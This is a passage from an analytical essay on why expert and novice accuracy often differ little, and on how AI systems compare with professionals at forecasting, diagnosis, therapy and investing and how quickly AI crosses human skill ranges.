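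Which comparison matters depends on the question. A patient choosing between two licensed doctors should care how licensed doctors differ, even if both would far outperform a layperson. A government deciding whether to require medical training needs to know how doctors compare with laypeople.

Researchers in Klein's tradition, who study people at work, object that experiments often remove the part of the job at which experts excel. For example, Bolger describes research showing that skilled typists type much faster than their reaction times should allow, because they read ahead and prepare the next keystrokes. They would lose this advantage in an experiment that showed them one letter at a time. But some artificial tasks preserve expertise. Experienced cocktail waiters were better than other people at remembering drinks orders even when dolls replaced the customers.

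Karelaia and Hogarth's data lend some support to this objection. In tasks with more than three signs, average accuracy was 0.62 when judges had to find or assess the signs themselves and 0.46 when researchers gave them the values. Goldberg's psychologists were also given the values, as 11 test scores for each patient. The tasks differed in other ways too, which may explain part of the difference in accuracy.

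Klein's side also has a measurement problem. Kahneman and Klein explain that researchers who study people at work most often identify experts by their peers' opinions, such as that a fire would not have spread as far if a certain captain had been there. The scientists in Burgman and colleagues' study also agreed about who the experts were, but their ratings barely predicted accuracy. Firefighters see one another's results far more often than those scientists did, so their opinions are probably more reliable, but those opinions don't measure the gap between experts and novices.

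Studying only hard cases can hide skill as well. In a hypothetical clinic, 80 of 100 patients have conditions that a doctor recognises 95% of the time and a layperson 40% of the time. For the other 20, the doctor is right 55% of the time and the layperson 50%. Over all 100 patients, the doctor gets 87 right and the layperson 42, a gap of 45 percentage points. A researcher who tests them only on the 20 hard cases would report a gap of five points.

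Finally, professionals may not be trying to maximise accuracy. If ten of 100 patients with chest pain are having a heart attack, a doctor who admits 30 people, including all ten, is "wrong" about 20 and scores 80%. Someone who sends everyone home scores 90%. Bolger thinks doctors often overdiagnose because they would rather treat a healthy patient than miss a sick one. Karelaia and Hogarth acknowledge that their method penalises both kinds of error equally, which may be inappropriate, particularly in field studies.

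These criticisms seriously weaken many findings that experts are no better than students. They do much less to explain why formulas beat experts, because both are usually tested on the same cases with the same faulty records. Faulty records should, if anything, make the formula's lead harder to detect.

### Nobody could do better, or nobody learned to

In terms of the equation, a range can be narrow because the task has low predictability or because people's knowledge or consistency is low. If a formula, a colleague or a briefly trained volunteer does clearly better with the same information, the others were performing below the limit set by the task's predictability. If nobody does, that limit may be low, or everyone may be overlooking the same thing.

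Bolger argues that there must be a low limit on how accurate clinical diagnosis can be, partly because formulas beat clinicians only narrowly. This is weak evidence, since a formula that adds up 11 test scores shows only how accurate a diagnosis based on their sum can be.

It is just as easy to blame the experts unfairly. Kaufmann and colleagues give figures for psychology experts in four tasks, such as predicting which psychiatric patients would become violent within a week. Predictability was 0.80 and consistency 0.85, but knowledge was only 0.17. The low knowledge figure may not mean that the experts failed to learn, because three of the four studies described only 33 to 40 people, with 17 to 19 signs each. A formula fitted to 19 meaningless numbers about each of 40 patients would typically correlate at about 0.7 with what the patients did. Unless the researchers corrected for this, much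 of the 0.80 could come from weights that fit chance patterns, which no judge could have learned.

According to Bolger, Camerer and Johnson argued in a 1991 review that experts can go wrong, even when there is something to learn, by favoring rules about combinations of signs. These rules are easy to apply and come with a plausible story, but they often rest on very few cases. Their example is Bucky Dent, an average baseball player who did exceptionally well for the New York Yankees in one World Series. He later became the team's manager because he could supposedly "come through when it mattered", but the Yankees did badly under him.

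Kahneman and Klein say that studies comparing clinicians with formulas have found clinicians missing weak signs that a formula used, but not strong ones. They expect people to find simple, strong signs if they have enough experience and quick feedback. But they also cite Michael Lewis's account of baseball scouts, who had ample opportunity to learn but often ignored important variables and gave too much weight to how a player looked.

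The table sorts the main tasks by the more likely cause of the narrow range.

| Task | Evidence | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Beating the stock market | Other professionals have usually already acted on what an analyst knows | Low ceiling |
| Predicting reoffending | A parole formula had a correlation of 0.22 with failure and interviewers 0.06 at most | Mostly a low ceiling, but also failure to learn |
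| Relieving patients' distress | Differences between therapists explain about 1% to 5% of outcomes | Both |
| Telling psychosis from neurosis by test scores | The best formula reached 0.46 and clinical psychologists 0.28 | Mostly failure to learn |
| Forecasting politics up to a year ahead | Superforecasters' errors were about half those of untrained people working alone | Mostly failure to learn |
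| Keeping up with medical guidelines | 72% of younger doctors and 49% of older ones said they followed mammogram advice | Failure to learn |
| Awarding wine medals | Judges often can't repeat their own scores | Inconsistency, with no outcome to check |

The case for a low ceiling is strongest for the stock market, where there is good reason to expect one and the data fit it. Even there, funds differ somewhat in skill before fees, and the ceiling applies only to beating other investors, not to judging companies.

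It is harder to tell how much of the narrow gap in predicting reoffending comes from the task. The parole interviewers learned almost nothing from the prisoners' records, but even the formula that beat them predicted poorly. If they had used the records perfectly, they would still have been wrong about many prisoners. Better information might allow more accurate predictions, so the limit on accuracy could be low only for the files that parole boards use now.

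Therapists have limited influence over whether their patients recover, so their results fall within a narrow range however well they learn. But the improvement in Calgary suggests that most could do a little better.

For political forecasts, some of the room for improvement may be out of reach for most people. Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters also matched or beat ordinary forecasters and undergraduates on laboratory tests of consistent and logical judgement. So part of their lead may come from general ability, which a diplomat won't gain from another decade of experience. Ordinary forecasters can close at least a little of the gap, since 45 minutes of training improved their forecasts. For forecasts decades ahead, nobody knows whether there is little room for improvement, because too few such forecasts have come due.

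Medical guidelines are the clearest case of experts failing to learn, because doctors can look them up. Telling psychosis from neurosis is also a fairly clear case, because the formula and the psychologists used the same test scores and the researchers checked the formula on new patients.

Wine doesn't fit either category well. There is no right answer, so nobody can say how predictable quality is. But a judge who gives the same wine quite different scores is inconsistent however quality is defined, and by the equation, his accuracy can't exceed his consistency.

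Sometimes experts fail to learn because of their employer. Bolger and his colleagues found that insurance underwriters reviewed no claims made more than five years after a policy began. The company probably had records of the early deaths that could have taught them most.

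## AI systems measured against professionals in these tasks

Large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, can make political forecasts, diagnose patients, talk to people with depression and choose investments. Comparisons with people are most informative in forecasting, because the answer to a question about next month can't be in a model's training data, and events eventually show which forecasts were right.

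### From the public to the superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test that sets 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Half of the questions, such as whether the Philippines will have more riots than usual in a given month, come from databases. The rest come from forecasting sites and prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price of a bet serves as a probability. ForecastBench compares AI systems with ordinary members of the public and with superforecasters.

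In 2024 the public's median forecast ranked second, behind the superforecasters and ahead of every language model. By October 2025 it had dropped to 22nd, according to Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?* The superforecasters still led, with a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 from February 2025, scored 0.101, and GPT-4, from March 2023, scored 0.131. Models were improving by about 0.016 a year, so the superforecasters' lead equaled about 15 months of progress.

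By July 2026, superforecasters' lead over the best AI systems was too small to distinguish from chance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* lists systems from the start-up Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind that had matched the superforecasters. Cassi's system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and has several models forecast the answer. Another model then reviews their reasoning and produces the final probability.

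The p-value for Cassi's system was 0.41, meaning that a system exactly as accurate as the superforecasters would fall at least this far behind them by chance about 41% of the time. The p-values for xAI's and Google DeepMind's systems were between 0.14 and 0.16, which is somewhat stronger evidence that the superforecasters were more accurate.

In forecasting, AI systems passed the public sometime between late 2024 and October 2025 and matched superforecasters by about July 2026, roughly 9 to 21 months later. The gap was longer on technical and scientific tests, where the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab estimates that models passed average people in late 2022 and specialists in 2025, though it had few human scores.

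The "novice" score on ForecastBench is the median of many people's forecasts, which is harder to beat than a typical individual's, so AI systems probably passed the typical individual before they passed the median. ForecastBench doesn't separately score credentialed experts of the kind Tetlock studied. His specialists were barely more accurate than assigning equal odds to every outcome, so AI systems probably passed people like them well before reaching the superforecasters' level.

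### Is the human score a fair one?

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected soon after the July announcement. *Not So Fast* points out that the superforecasters made their forecasts once, in July 2024, mostly working alone and with little updating. The AI systems have since answered different questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable over time. The institute acknowledges this and planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

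The age of the human forecasts probably matters less than the conditions under which they were made. Superforecasters are unlikely to have improved much in two years, except by using AI. But teamwork cut untrained forecasters' errors by about 18% in the middle weeks of the Good Judgment Project's questions. If it did the same for superforecasters, their score would fall from 0.081 to about 0.066, an improvement equal to almost another year of AI progress. The actual benefit would probably be smaller, because taking the median of several people's forecasts already removes some of their errors.

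Superforecasters quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argue that because new AI systems enter every two weeks, one will eventually beat the human score by luck. This is a good reason to distrust any single system's first place, but luck is a less convincing explanation for the institute's finding that 17 submissions had already passed the superforecasters on database questions. Some of those submissions, however, came from the same developer and probably make similar mistakes.

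On market questions, the benchmark shows forecasters the market's price. Prices are usually accurate, so a system can score well by staying close to them, without making a forecast of its own. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its instructions, and that it gave the exact price on 26 of 122 questions.

Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* what copying alone would score. The table shows scores on market questions in August 2026, using the Brier Index. Perfect forecasts score 100 and, according to Epoch AI, an uninformed guess scores 50.

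| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own basic models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who copies the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI | 76.6 |

The basic models did little better than guessing without the market price, and when given the price they did worse than if they had copied it. Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market. The test is slightly harsh because it uses the market price on the day forecasts were due, while the forecasters saw one from ten days earlier.

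Cassi's system seems to be an exception, since it scored almost six points more than it would have by copying the market prices. The superforecasters also saw the prices and improved on them. But Cassi's one-point lead over them means little, because only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had been settled.

### Bots and people on the same questions

The forecasting site Metaculus avoids most of these problems by having AI systems, or "bots", and people answer the same questions in the same season. It compares a team of the ten best bots with ten paid professionals, whom it calls Pros. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' average score per question relative to the Pros, where zero would be a tie.

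| Season | Bots' score against the Pros | Was the Pros' lead significant? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | no |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | no |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | no |

The bots made no visible progress against the Pros for a year, then closed nearly all of the gap within the next year. The questions and competitors change each season, so some of the early movement is noise, but it is hard to explain the change from −20 to −1 by that alone.

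When Wilson ranked the Pros and the bots individually for summer 2026, Pros took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten the season before. The best human forecasters may still have been ahead of the best bot, though a few lucky seasons can't be told apart from skill in a field of this size.

Metaculus also runs an open competition, the Metaculus Cup. On 5 September 2026 an AI system won it for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Hundreds of entrants forecast outcomes such as the price of oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winning bot, estimated that he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. It beat bots from four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million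 between them.

The result somewhat surprised forecasters. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that in July the Metaculus crowd gave a bot a 15% chance of winning that cup. In the spring, people had taken the top two places and a bot from the start-up Preseen had come third. Partway through the summer, Preseen's bot was in about 40th place.

Such swings are normal in a contest of about 50 questions, so a single win is weak evidence that bots are better than people. The entrants also may not be the world's best forecasters. A forecaster who works with Preseen writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026) that these results are closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head tests. Wilson's figures support this caution, since professionals took the top four places in the same season.

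The AI systems' advantage seems to come mostly from research. Telling the Future describes Preseen's bot reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic and monitoring Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans, which few people would do for a single question. It also argues that bots still miss connections other forecasters would make and are sometimes too confident.

Language models without the extra machinery were somewhat behind. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that they would pass its users' combined forecast by April 2026 and the Pros by mid-2027. According to Astral Codex Ten, data through May showed the best of them approaching the users' forecast but not yet past it, so the first projection was a little early.

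Nobody yet knows whether AI systems will level off near the best human performance or keep improving. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, because people are already close to the limit of how well such events can be predicted. A tie with the superforecasters fits that prediction, but it also fits the view that AI systems are still improving and will go on to surpass them.

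All these results concern short-term, well-defined questions. The cup's questions resolve within about four months, so its results are weak evidence of how well AI systems can forecast the 2030s. Decision-makers also often want to know what would happen if they chose one policy over another. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts there thought the systems had since improved but were still behind top superforecasters.

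### Diagnosing patients

Researchers at Harvard and a Boston hospital tested o1-preview, a model OpenAI released in 2024, on 76 real emergency cases. They compared its diagnoses with those of two senior doctors in internal medicine, and two other senior doctors judged all the diagnoses without knowing their source (Fortune, 2026). The model had only the electronic records available at the time, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026).

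When patients had just arrived, the model found the correct diagnosis or one very close to it in 67.1% of cases, compared with 50.0% and 55.3% for the two doctors (epocrates). It did at least as well as the doctors at later stages, but its lead was largest at the start, when the least information was available.

The model was right for nine more patients than the better doctor and 13 more than the other. If the results were independent, such a gap would typically vary by six patients in either direction by chance, so the model's lead over the better doctor is suggestive and its lead over the other is more convincing. Two doctors are also a small sample, and neither specialized in emergency medicine.

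Diagnosis is only part of a doctor's job. Brodeur, one of the researchers, warned that a model could name the right disease and still recommend unnecessary tests that might harm the patient (Scientific Frontline's *Study Suggests AI Is Good Enough at Diagnosing Complex Medical Cases* (2026)). But the study tested o1-preview, which was already old when the results appeared. OpenAI's newest model in December 2026 was GPT-6.2 Astra (thezvi's *AI #197*), so the study probably understates what current systems can do.

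### Doctors who use the model

Most patients will come across these systems through a doctor who uses one. Two randomised trials tested how much that helps, using scores on written cases.

| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians, GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| *From Tool to Teammate*, 70 clinicians, a customised GPT | 75% | 82% or 85% | 90% |

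The first trial, from 2024, tested a model that is now outdated, GPT-4, but its result still matters. Physicians who could consult GPT-4 scored almost no better than those who couldn't, while GPT-4 alone outscored the physicians without it by an estimated 16 points (confidence interval 2 to 30). According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the researchers suggested that the physicians may have written poor instructions for the model or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the researchers didn't test either explanation. If the second is right, the physicians made a similar mistake to the baseball experts who overrode a simple rule too often.

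In *From Tool to Teammate*, the doctor and the system each made an assessment, and the system then summarized where they agreed and disagreed. Doctors scored 85% when the system's opinion came first and 82% when it came second. Both groups clearly outperformed doctors without AI. This suggests that how doctors receive the advice makes a large difference, though the trials used different cases and versions of the technology.

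*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a radiology study, found that physicians who got the model's standard answer were 5 points more accurate than those without advice, and those who got a list of possible diagnoses were 2.5 points more accurate. Neither gain was statistically significant. The study also found that the format of the advice mattered a lot.

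Whether junior and senior doctors perform differently depends on the cases. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, 28 physicians diagnosed five cases of rare blood diseases. Seven had just finished their residency, seven were senior doctors in other fields, and 14 were blood specialists at two levels of seniority. The specialists did significantly better than the other two groups. After all the physicians had seen a language model's suggested diagnoses, the groups no longer differed significantly.

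The model seems to have given the less experienced doctors most of what the specialists knew about these cases. However, with seven doctors per group and five cases, the study could have missed a moderate remaining difference. Naming a rare disease may also suit a system trained on most of the medical literature unusually well.

*Evaluation of Large Language Models for Radiologists' Support* compared nine language models with doctors on questions about breast cancer and found no significant difference between any model and the senior doctors, specialist trainees or residents. Senior doctors and specialist trainees both averaged 2.81, while the models' averages ranged from 2.35 to 3. ChatGPT-4o mini, a small and now outdated model, scored 3 on every question.

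If 3 was the maximum score, the questions were too easy to reveal differences in skill, as with the chess players who were all equally quick to notice a king in check. Without that ceiling, the result would suggest that the models overtook junior and senior doctors at the same time.

The evidence on diagnosis therefore doesn't show when AI passed residents or when it passed fully qualified doctors. In the Goh trial, GPT-4 was already ahead of a group of 50 doctors (24 residents and 26 fully qualified) with a median of three years in practice (*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*). To see whether AI passed one group before the other, researchers would have to give the same hard cases to several generations of models and report the residents' scores separately.

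### Chatbots as therapists

*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz et al., 2025) reports the first randomised trial of a therapy chatbot built on generative AI. The trial randomly assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder, to use Therabot, a chatbot developed by researchers at Dartmouth College, for four weeks or to join a waiting list.

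Among people with depression, scores on a 27-point scale fell by about 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 on the waiting list. The estimated effect size was between 0.85 and 0.90, which would leave the average user better off than about 80% of those who waited.

That matches the standard estimate for ordinary psychotherapy against no treatment, but it doesn't show that Therabot is as good as a therapist, because the two figures come from different studies of different patients. People on a waiting list may also feel worse because they know they are missing out, and people who volunteer to try a chatbot may be unusually willing to like it. Users rated their relationship with Therabot about as highly as patients rate theirs with human therapists, but as with the trainees whose patients liked them more and more, a better relationship doesn't guarantee better symptoms.

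Only a trial that assigns patients to either the chatbot or a therapist could settle the question, and it would have to be large. Therapists at the American counselling centre typically differed from their average by only about 0.11 in effect size. Researchers would need about 3,100 patients, 15 times as many as in the Therabot trial, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 between a chatbot and a group of therapists.

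Therapists in their first and tenth years get almost the same results, so a chatbot that matched the beginners would also match the experienced therapists. Asking whether AI passes novices before experts may therefore not make much sense for therapy. The trial of the chatbot Therabot did not compare it with therapists at either level.

### Picking investments

Unlike forecasting tournaments, tests of whether a model can pick shares usually use past years, because waiting for new results is slow. But a model's training text from 2025 may include which companies did well in 2024. If the model recommends those companies for January 2024, it may be reproducing that information rather than predicting. Removing the dates from the question may not help if the company's circumstances still identify it.

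Testing a model only on the months after its training data ends keeps it from having seen the results, but leaves very short records. If luck gives a portfolio's yearly return a standard deviation of five percentage points, a model with one clean year needs an edge of ten points to be two standard errors above zero, and a model with two years needs about seven. Few fund managers have a true edge of even 2.5 points. Detecting an edge that small would take many years of results, and the developer will have replaced the model by then.

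The Financial Times tested an AI system on the US central bank's interest rate decisions from November 2024 onward, controlling for what the model could have known. According to Good Judgment, the system matched the market's predictions. It relied heavily on market prices, as the weaker ForecastBench entries did. Good Judgment says superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions, but it sells their forecasts. The bank makes eight decisions a year, so there were only about 14 to compare by July 2026.

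The most striking results come from people with a commercial interest in them. Astral Codex Ten describes a founder who said his company's AI was beating the stock market by 25% with a portfolio designed to cancel out general market movements, though the article's author notes that this could be luck. According to the Hindustan Times, one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history.

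In a fair market, no strategy has better than a 1 in 55,000 chance of multiplying a customer's money 55,000 times. But if a million customers bet as recklessly as possible, about 18 of them would manage it by luck. Few people bet that way, and Preseen's bots have also done well in tournaments, including first place in a Metaculus contest on financial questions. So the developer probably had a real edge, though the most successful account is a poor guide to its size.

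The developer told Astral Codex Ten that he couldn't repeat the feat because his AI had already taken most of the easy money and rivals with similar systems were competing for the rest. Fund managers face the same competition. The start-up Mantic already has customers who use its forecasts when they trade, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. As more traders use such forecasts, each system's advantage over the market should shrink.

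An AI system can match novices and professionals at stock picking without any skill, because shares chosen at random earn about the market's return on average, before costs. To show skill, it would have to beat the market for years on outcomes it couldn't have seen, and public claims of AI systems beating the market so far cover only months.

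## Whether AI crosses a narrow skill range almost at once

AI systems took roughly 9 to 21 months to go from the public's level at forecasting to the superforecasters' level. Chess programs took about 49 years to go from beginner to better than any human. The width of the human skill range might explain part of this difference. The time AI takes to cross a range is its width divided by the speed of progress, so AI should cross a narrow range quickly.

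Chess players have Elo ratings, which rise when they win and fall when they lose. A beginner is rated about 800, and the highest human rating on record is 2882. According to *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), by the research project AI Impacts, a program played at about 800 in 1957, and the program Rybka reached 2902 in 2006. That is a gain of about 2,100 points in 49 years, or 43 a year. At that rate, if the best human had been only 100 points better than a beginner, programs would have crossed the range in about 2.3 years.

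In chess, a player rated 100 points above an opponent would score about 64%. Some professions have a narrower range of skill than that. An experienced clinician is more accurate than an inexperienced one about 53% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of about 20 points in chess. Chess programs gained that much in six months. The comparison is loose, because clinicians don't play against each other, but it shows why people expect AI to cross such ranges almost at once.

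AI Impacts acknowledges that the 1957 rating is poorly sourced, but later ratings show a similar rate of improvement. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* reports that the best program on a Swedish rating list had 1631 points in 1984 and that programs passed the best humans by 2005, which works out at nearly 60 points a year. Programs kept improving by about 47 points a year, to 3558 in 2020, with no sudden change when they passed the human champion.

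AI progress isn't always steady. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of language models that became much better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. A jump like that could move AI from below a narrow skill range to above it between one version and the next, so that nobody ever tests a system inside the range.

### The village idiot and Einstein

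The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known case that the human range of intelligence is narrow. In *My Childhood Role Model*, he contrasts the everyday scale, which runs from the village idiot to Einstein, with one he prefers. On his scale, a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all sit near the left end, and the line continues far to the right. He argues that Einstein and the village idiot have the same brain parts, so their designs are far closer to each other than either is to a chimpanzee's. When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw a drawing of this second scale in 2006, he said that Einstein should be far off to the right.

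Yudkowsky's essay is about distances between brain designs, but many readers concluded that AI would also cross the human range quickly. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, by the writer Scott Alexander, gives the example of an AI that could reach the level of an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein's on 2 January. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the same point with the line "The train doesn't stop at Humanville Station", quoted in *Two explanations for variation in human abilities*.

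Similar designs don't guarantee similar performance, however. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* points out that breaking a random part often makes a machine worse, but this doesn't mean the machine was easy to design. If harmful mutations keep breaking small parts of human brains, people will differ a lot in ability even though they share a blueprint. An engineer who has matched the broken machine may still have most of the work left to match the intact one. Yudkowsky has since acknowledged that he underestimated how long AI would take to get from seeming like a village idiot to seeming like Einstein.

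### How long the crossings took

The table gives estimates for seven tasks. The estimates for draughts (checkers) and the video game StarCraft come from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* and *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020). The estimate for limit hold 'em, a form of poker with fixed bets, comes from *AI Performance on Human Tasks*.

| Task | Starting level | Final level | Years |
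|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | beginner | better than any human | 49 |
| Draughts | beginner | better than any human | about 38 |
| Go | beginner | better than any human | over 30 |
| StarCraft | beginner | top professional | about 21 |
| Limit hold 'em | above average | unbeatable | 18 |
| Diabetic eye disease | just below eye doctors | level with eye doctors | 10 to 20 |
| Naming objects in photographs | untrained person | trained person | 3 |

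AI's progress in games is weak evidence of how fast it would cross the skill range in professions where experts barely outperform novices. Practice teaches little in those professions, but it makes game players much better because games give quick, clear feedback. *Two explanations for variation in human abilities* argues that people learn at fairly similar speeds but end up with very different levels of competence because some practise far more. Magnus Carlsen, for example, has played chess for several hours a day since he was five. AI Impacts warns that slow crossings may be less common outside board games.

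AI crossed the human skill range in image recognition quickly because it was improving very fast, even though the range was wide. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (AI Impacts, 2020) covers a test that allows five guesses about what each image shows. Five casual testers had a median error rate of 19%, nearly four times the 5.1% of the better of two trained annotators. The winning program in 2012 had an error rate of 15.3%, and one in 2015 had 4.5%.

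This figure also depends on who counts as a novice and who counts as an expert. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* treats 5.1% as the average human error rate and half of that as superhuman, so AI took four years to go from beginner to superhuman, from 2013 to 2017. It also cites research that about 6% of the labels are wrong. When a program's error rate is below 6%, some of its success may come from learning the labellers' habits.

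Diabetic retinopathy, eye damage caused by diabetes, is the clearest evidence against the simple argument. Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* compares the average eye doctor with programs that look for the disease in photographs of the eye. If 100 of 1,000 people screened had the disease, then at the rates Johnson reports, the average doctor would catch 82 of them and raise 45 false alarms. A 1996 program would catch 88 and raise about 150 false alarms, and a 2016 program from Google would catch 97 or 98 and raise about 60.

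The 1996 program was therefore already close to the doctors, with more false alarms but fewer missed cases. No program matched them on both counts until 2016. Johnson calls this around ten years, but the two dates are 20 years apart. Although the gap was narrow, programs took a long time to close it because progress was slow.

### Why the human range looked so wide

In his 2017 essay, Alexander accepted the evidence from games but still found Yudkowsky's argument hard to dismiss, because a mouse seems much further from an average person in intelligence than the average person is from Einstein. He considered several ways to reconcile the evidence with the argument.

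Harmful mutations could explain why people vary, but Alexander wasn't satisfied because they don't explain why the variation should be so large next to the gap between people and mice. He then suggested that chess is unnatural for human brains. He compared a bad chess player to a girl whose powerful gaming computer can run only Minecraft, so she has to build a slow calculator out of Minecraft blocks. The player may be using his brain about as inefficiently, which would put him close to the worst possible play. But Alexander noticed that self-driving cars were then stuck between bad and good drivers, although driving uses abilities that brains evolved for.

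He also considered that AI might be far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, so that its average falls somewhere in the human range, but he was surprised that this would happen so often. One of his readers offered a good explanation, which is that people only hold contests between humans and computers when both have a chance, and so don't hold them for tasks like adding up spreadsheets.

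Alexander's last suggestion was that the human range really is vast. Suppose a mouse scores 10 on a scale of intelligence, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. An AI project that reached the chimpanzee's level in five years and kept the same pace would need another 45 years to reach Einstein's. He worried, though, that if evolution could raise intelligence so far so quickly, engineers might be able to do the same.

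The argument about professions doesn't depend on which of these is right, because people can differ widely in general intelligence and still get similar results at a particular task. Einstein could be far more intelligent than the average parole interviewer and still predict reoffending about as badly, if the prisoners' files contain little useful information. Likewise, AI could cross the skill range for parole decisions in a month while still being far less intelligent than Einstein.

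### A low ceiling and a failure to learn

What happens when AI reaches a narrow skill range depends on whether the range is narrow because the task allows little improvement or because people failed to learn. In an invented example, novices get 64% of cases right and experts 65% in each of two professions, but the best possible score is 66% in the first and 72% in the second. In both, AI starts at 60% and closes half of its remaining distance to the best possible score each year. It would take three years to pass experts in the first profession and one year in the second.

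| | Ceiling of 66% | Ceiling of 72% |
|---|---|---|
| AI passes novices after | 1.6 years | 0.6 years |
| AI passes experts after | 2.6 years | 0.8 years |
| Time between the two | 1 year | 10 weeks |
| AI's accuracy after 5 years | 65.8% | 71.6% |

The gap between novices and experts is one point in both professions, but AI takes about five times as long to cross it in the profession with the lower ceiling, because by the time it reaches the gap it has already made most of the possible improvement. Assuming a constant speed of improvement would give the same crossing time for both.

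On real tasks with a low limit on performance, machines often start close to that limit. A rule that used only age and previous convictions predicted reoffending about as well as a commercial tool, so a much more powerful system can add little without better information.

AI can surpass people in areas where they failed to learn, and then keep improving. A doctor who trained 30 years ago may not know the current guideline on mammograms, but a system with access to the guidelines can look it up for every patient. Its advantage over such doctors should grow each time the guidelines change.

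### Seventy years of formulas

In some professions, machines passed the experts long before modern AI. Formulas were matching or beating clinicians by 1954, yet more than two decades later the Pennsylvania parole board still followed its interviewers' recommendations almost every time.

One reason formulas didn't replace clinicians' judgment may be that the gain in accuracy was small. If a formula gets 70% right and a clinician 65%, a hospital manager can easily decide that the difference isn't worth an argument with the staff. Somebody also had to collect and score the information for the formulas, and their obvious mistakes put people off. So AI's effect on such professions may depend more on cost and convenience than on accuracy. A language model can read a patient's notes without anyone scoring them first, which removes one obstacle formulas faced.

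The lack of change since 1954 is strong evidence that employers don't automatically switch to a machine when it becomes more accurate, but only weak evidence that nothing will change now.

### Would a machine learn any more than people did?

When a psychologist never learns what happened to her patients, a machine has no record of their outcomes to learn from either. Machines also tend to need more examples than people. *Two explanations for variation in human abilities* estimates that the Go program AlphaGo played a hundred million games to reach the level of the champion Lee Sedol, who had played about 50,000. A computer can generate more Go games by playing against itself, but it can't generate real patients.

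This objection is right about outcomes that nobody records, such as how rejected job applicants would have performed. It is much weaker where outcomes are recorded but never reach the professional. For example, an emergency doctor may never learn that another hospital recorded the death of a patient he sent home. A system trained on both hospitals' records could learn from thousands of such cases. It may need far fewer examples than AlphaGo's hundred million, since the formula that beat psychologists at telling psychosis from neurosis came from a study of only 861 patients.

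A machine trained on human judgements can do better than the people who made them, because averaging removes some of their errors. The model of Gus, the loan officer, outperformed him because it applied his rule consistently. In research on diabetic retinopathy, the "correct" diagnosis usually comes from several experts' pooled opinions, and individual doctors make mistakes when scored against it. A program that learns to predict the pooled opinion can beat each doctor without seeing any patient's later history.

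A program trained and tested on experts' pooled judgments can't easily outperform them as a group. If all the experts share a mistake, the program will learn it and the test will count it as correct. Results since 2016 are consistent with a limit near the top of the human range. Health Data Management's *Clinician-AI combination is best in diagnosing diabetic retinopathy* describes a study in which an algorithm was significantly more accurate than general eye doctors but about as accurate as retina specialists. Other products do worse. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* reports a comparison of seven algorithms on 311,604 images. They caught between 51% and 86% of diseased cases, and most did no better than human graders.

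A computer that can check its own answers is not limited by human examples. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, describes a version of AlphaGo that learned only by playing against itself. It won 89 of 100 games against the version that had defeated the world's top-ranked player, a lead of roughly 360 Elo points. AI has also improved quickly at mathematics. *Hurtling through 2026* reports that AI systems won gold at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, but all failed the last of its six problems. In July 2026, several got a perfect score.

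Nothing like this is available for a wine medal or a personality description, so I expect imitation to matter most in those tasks.

### A task is smaller than a job

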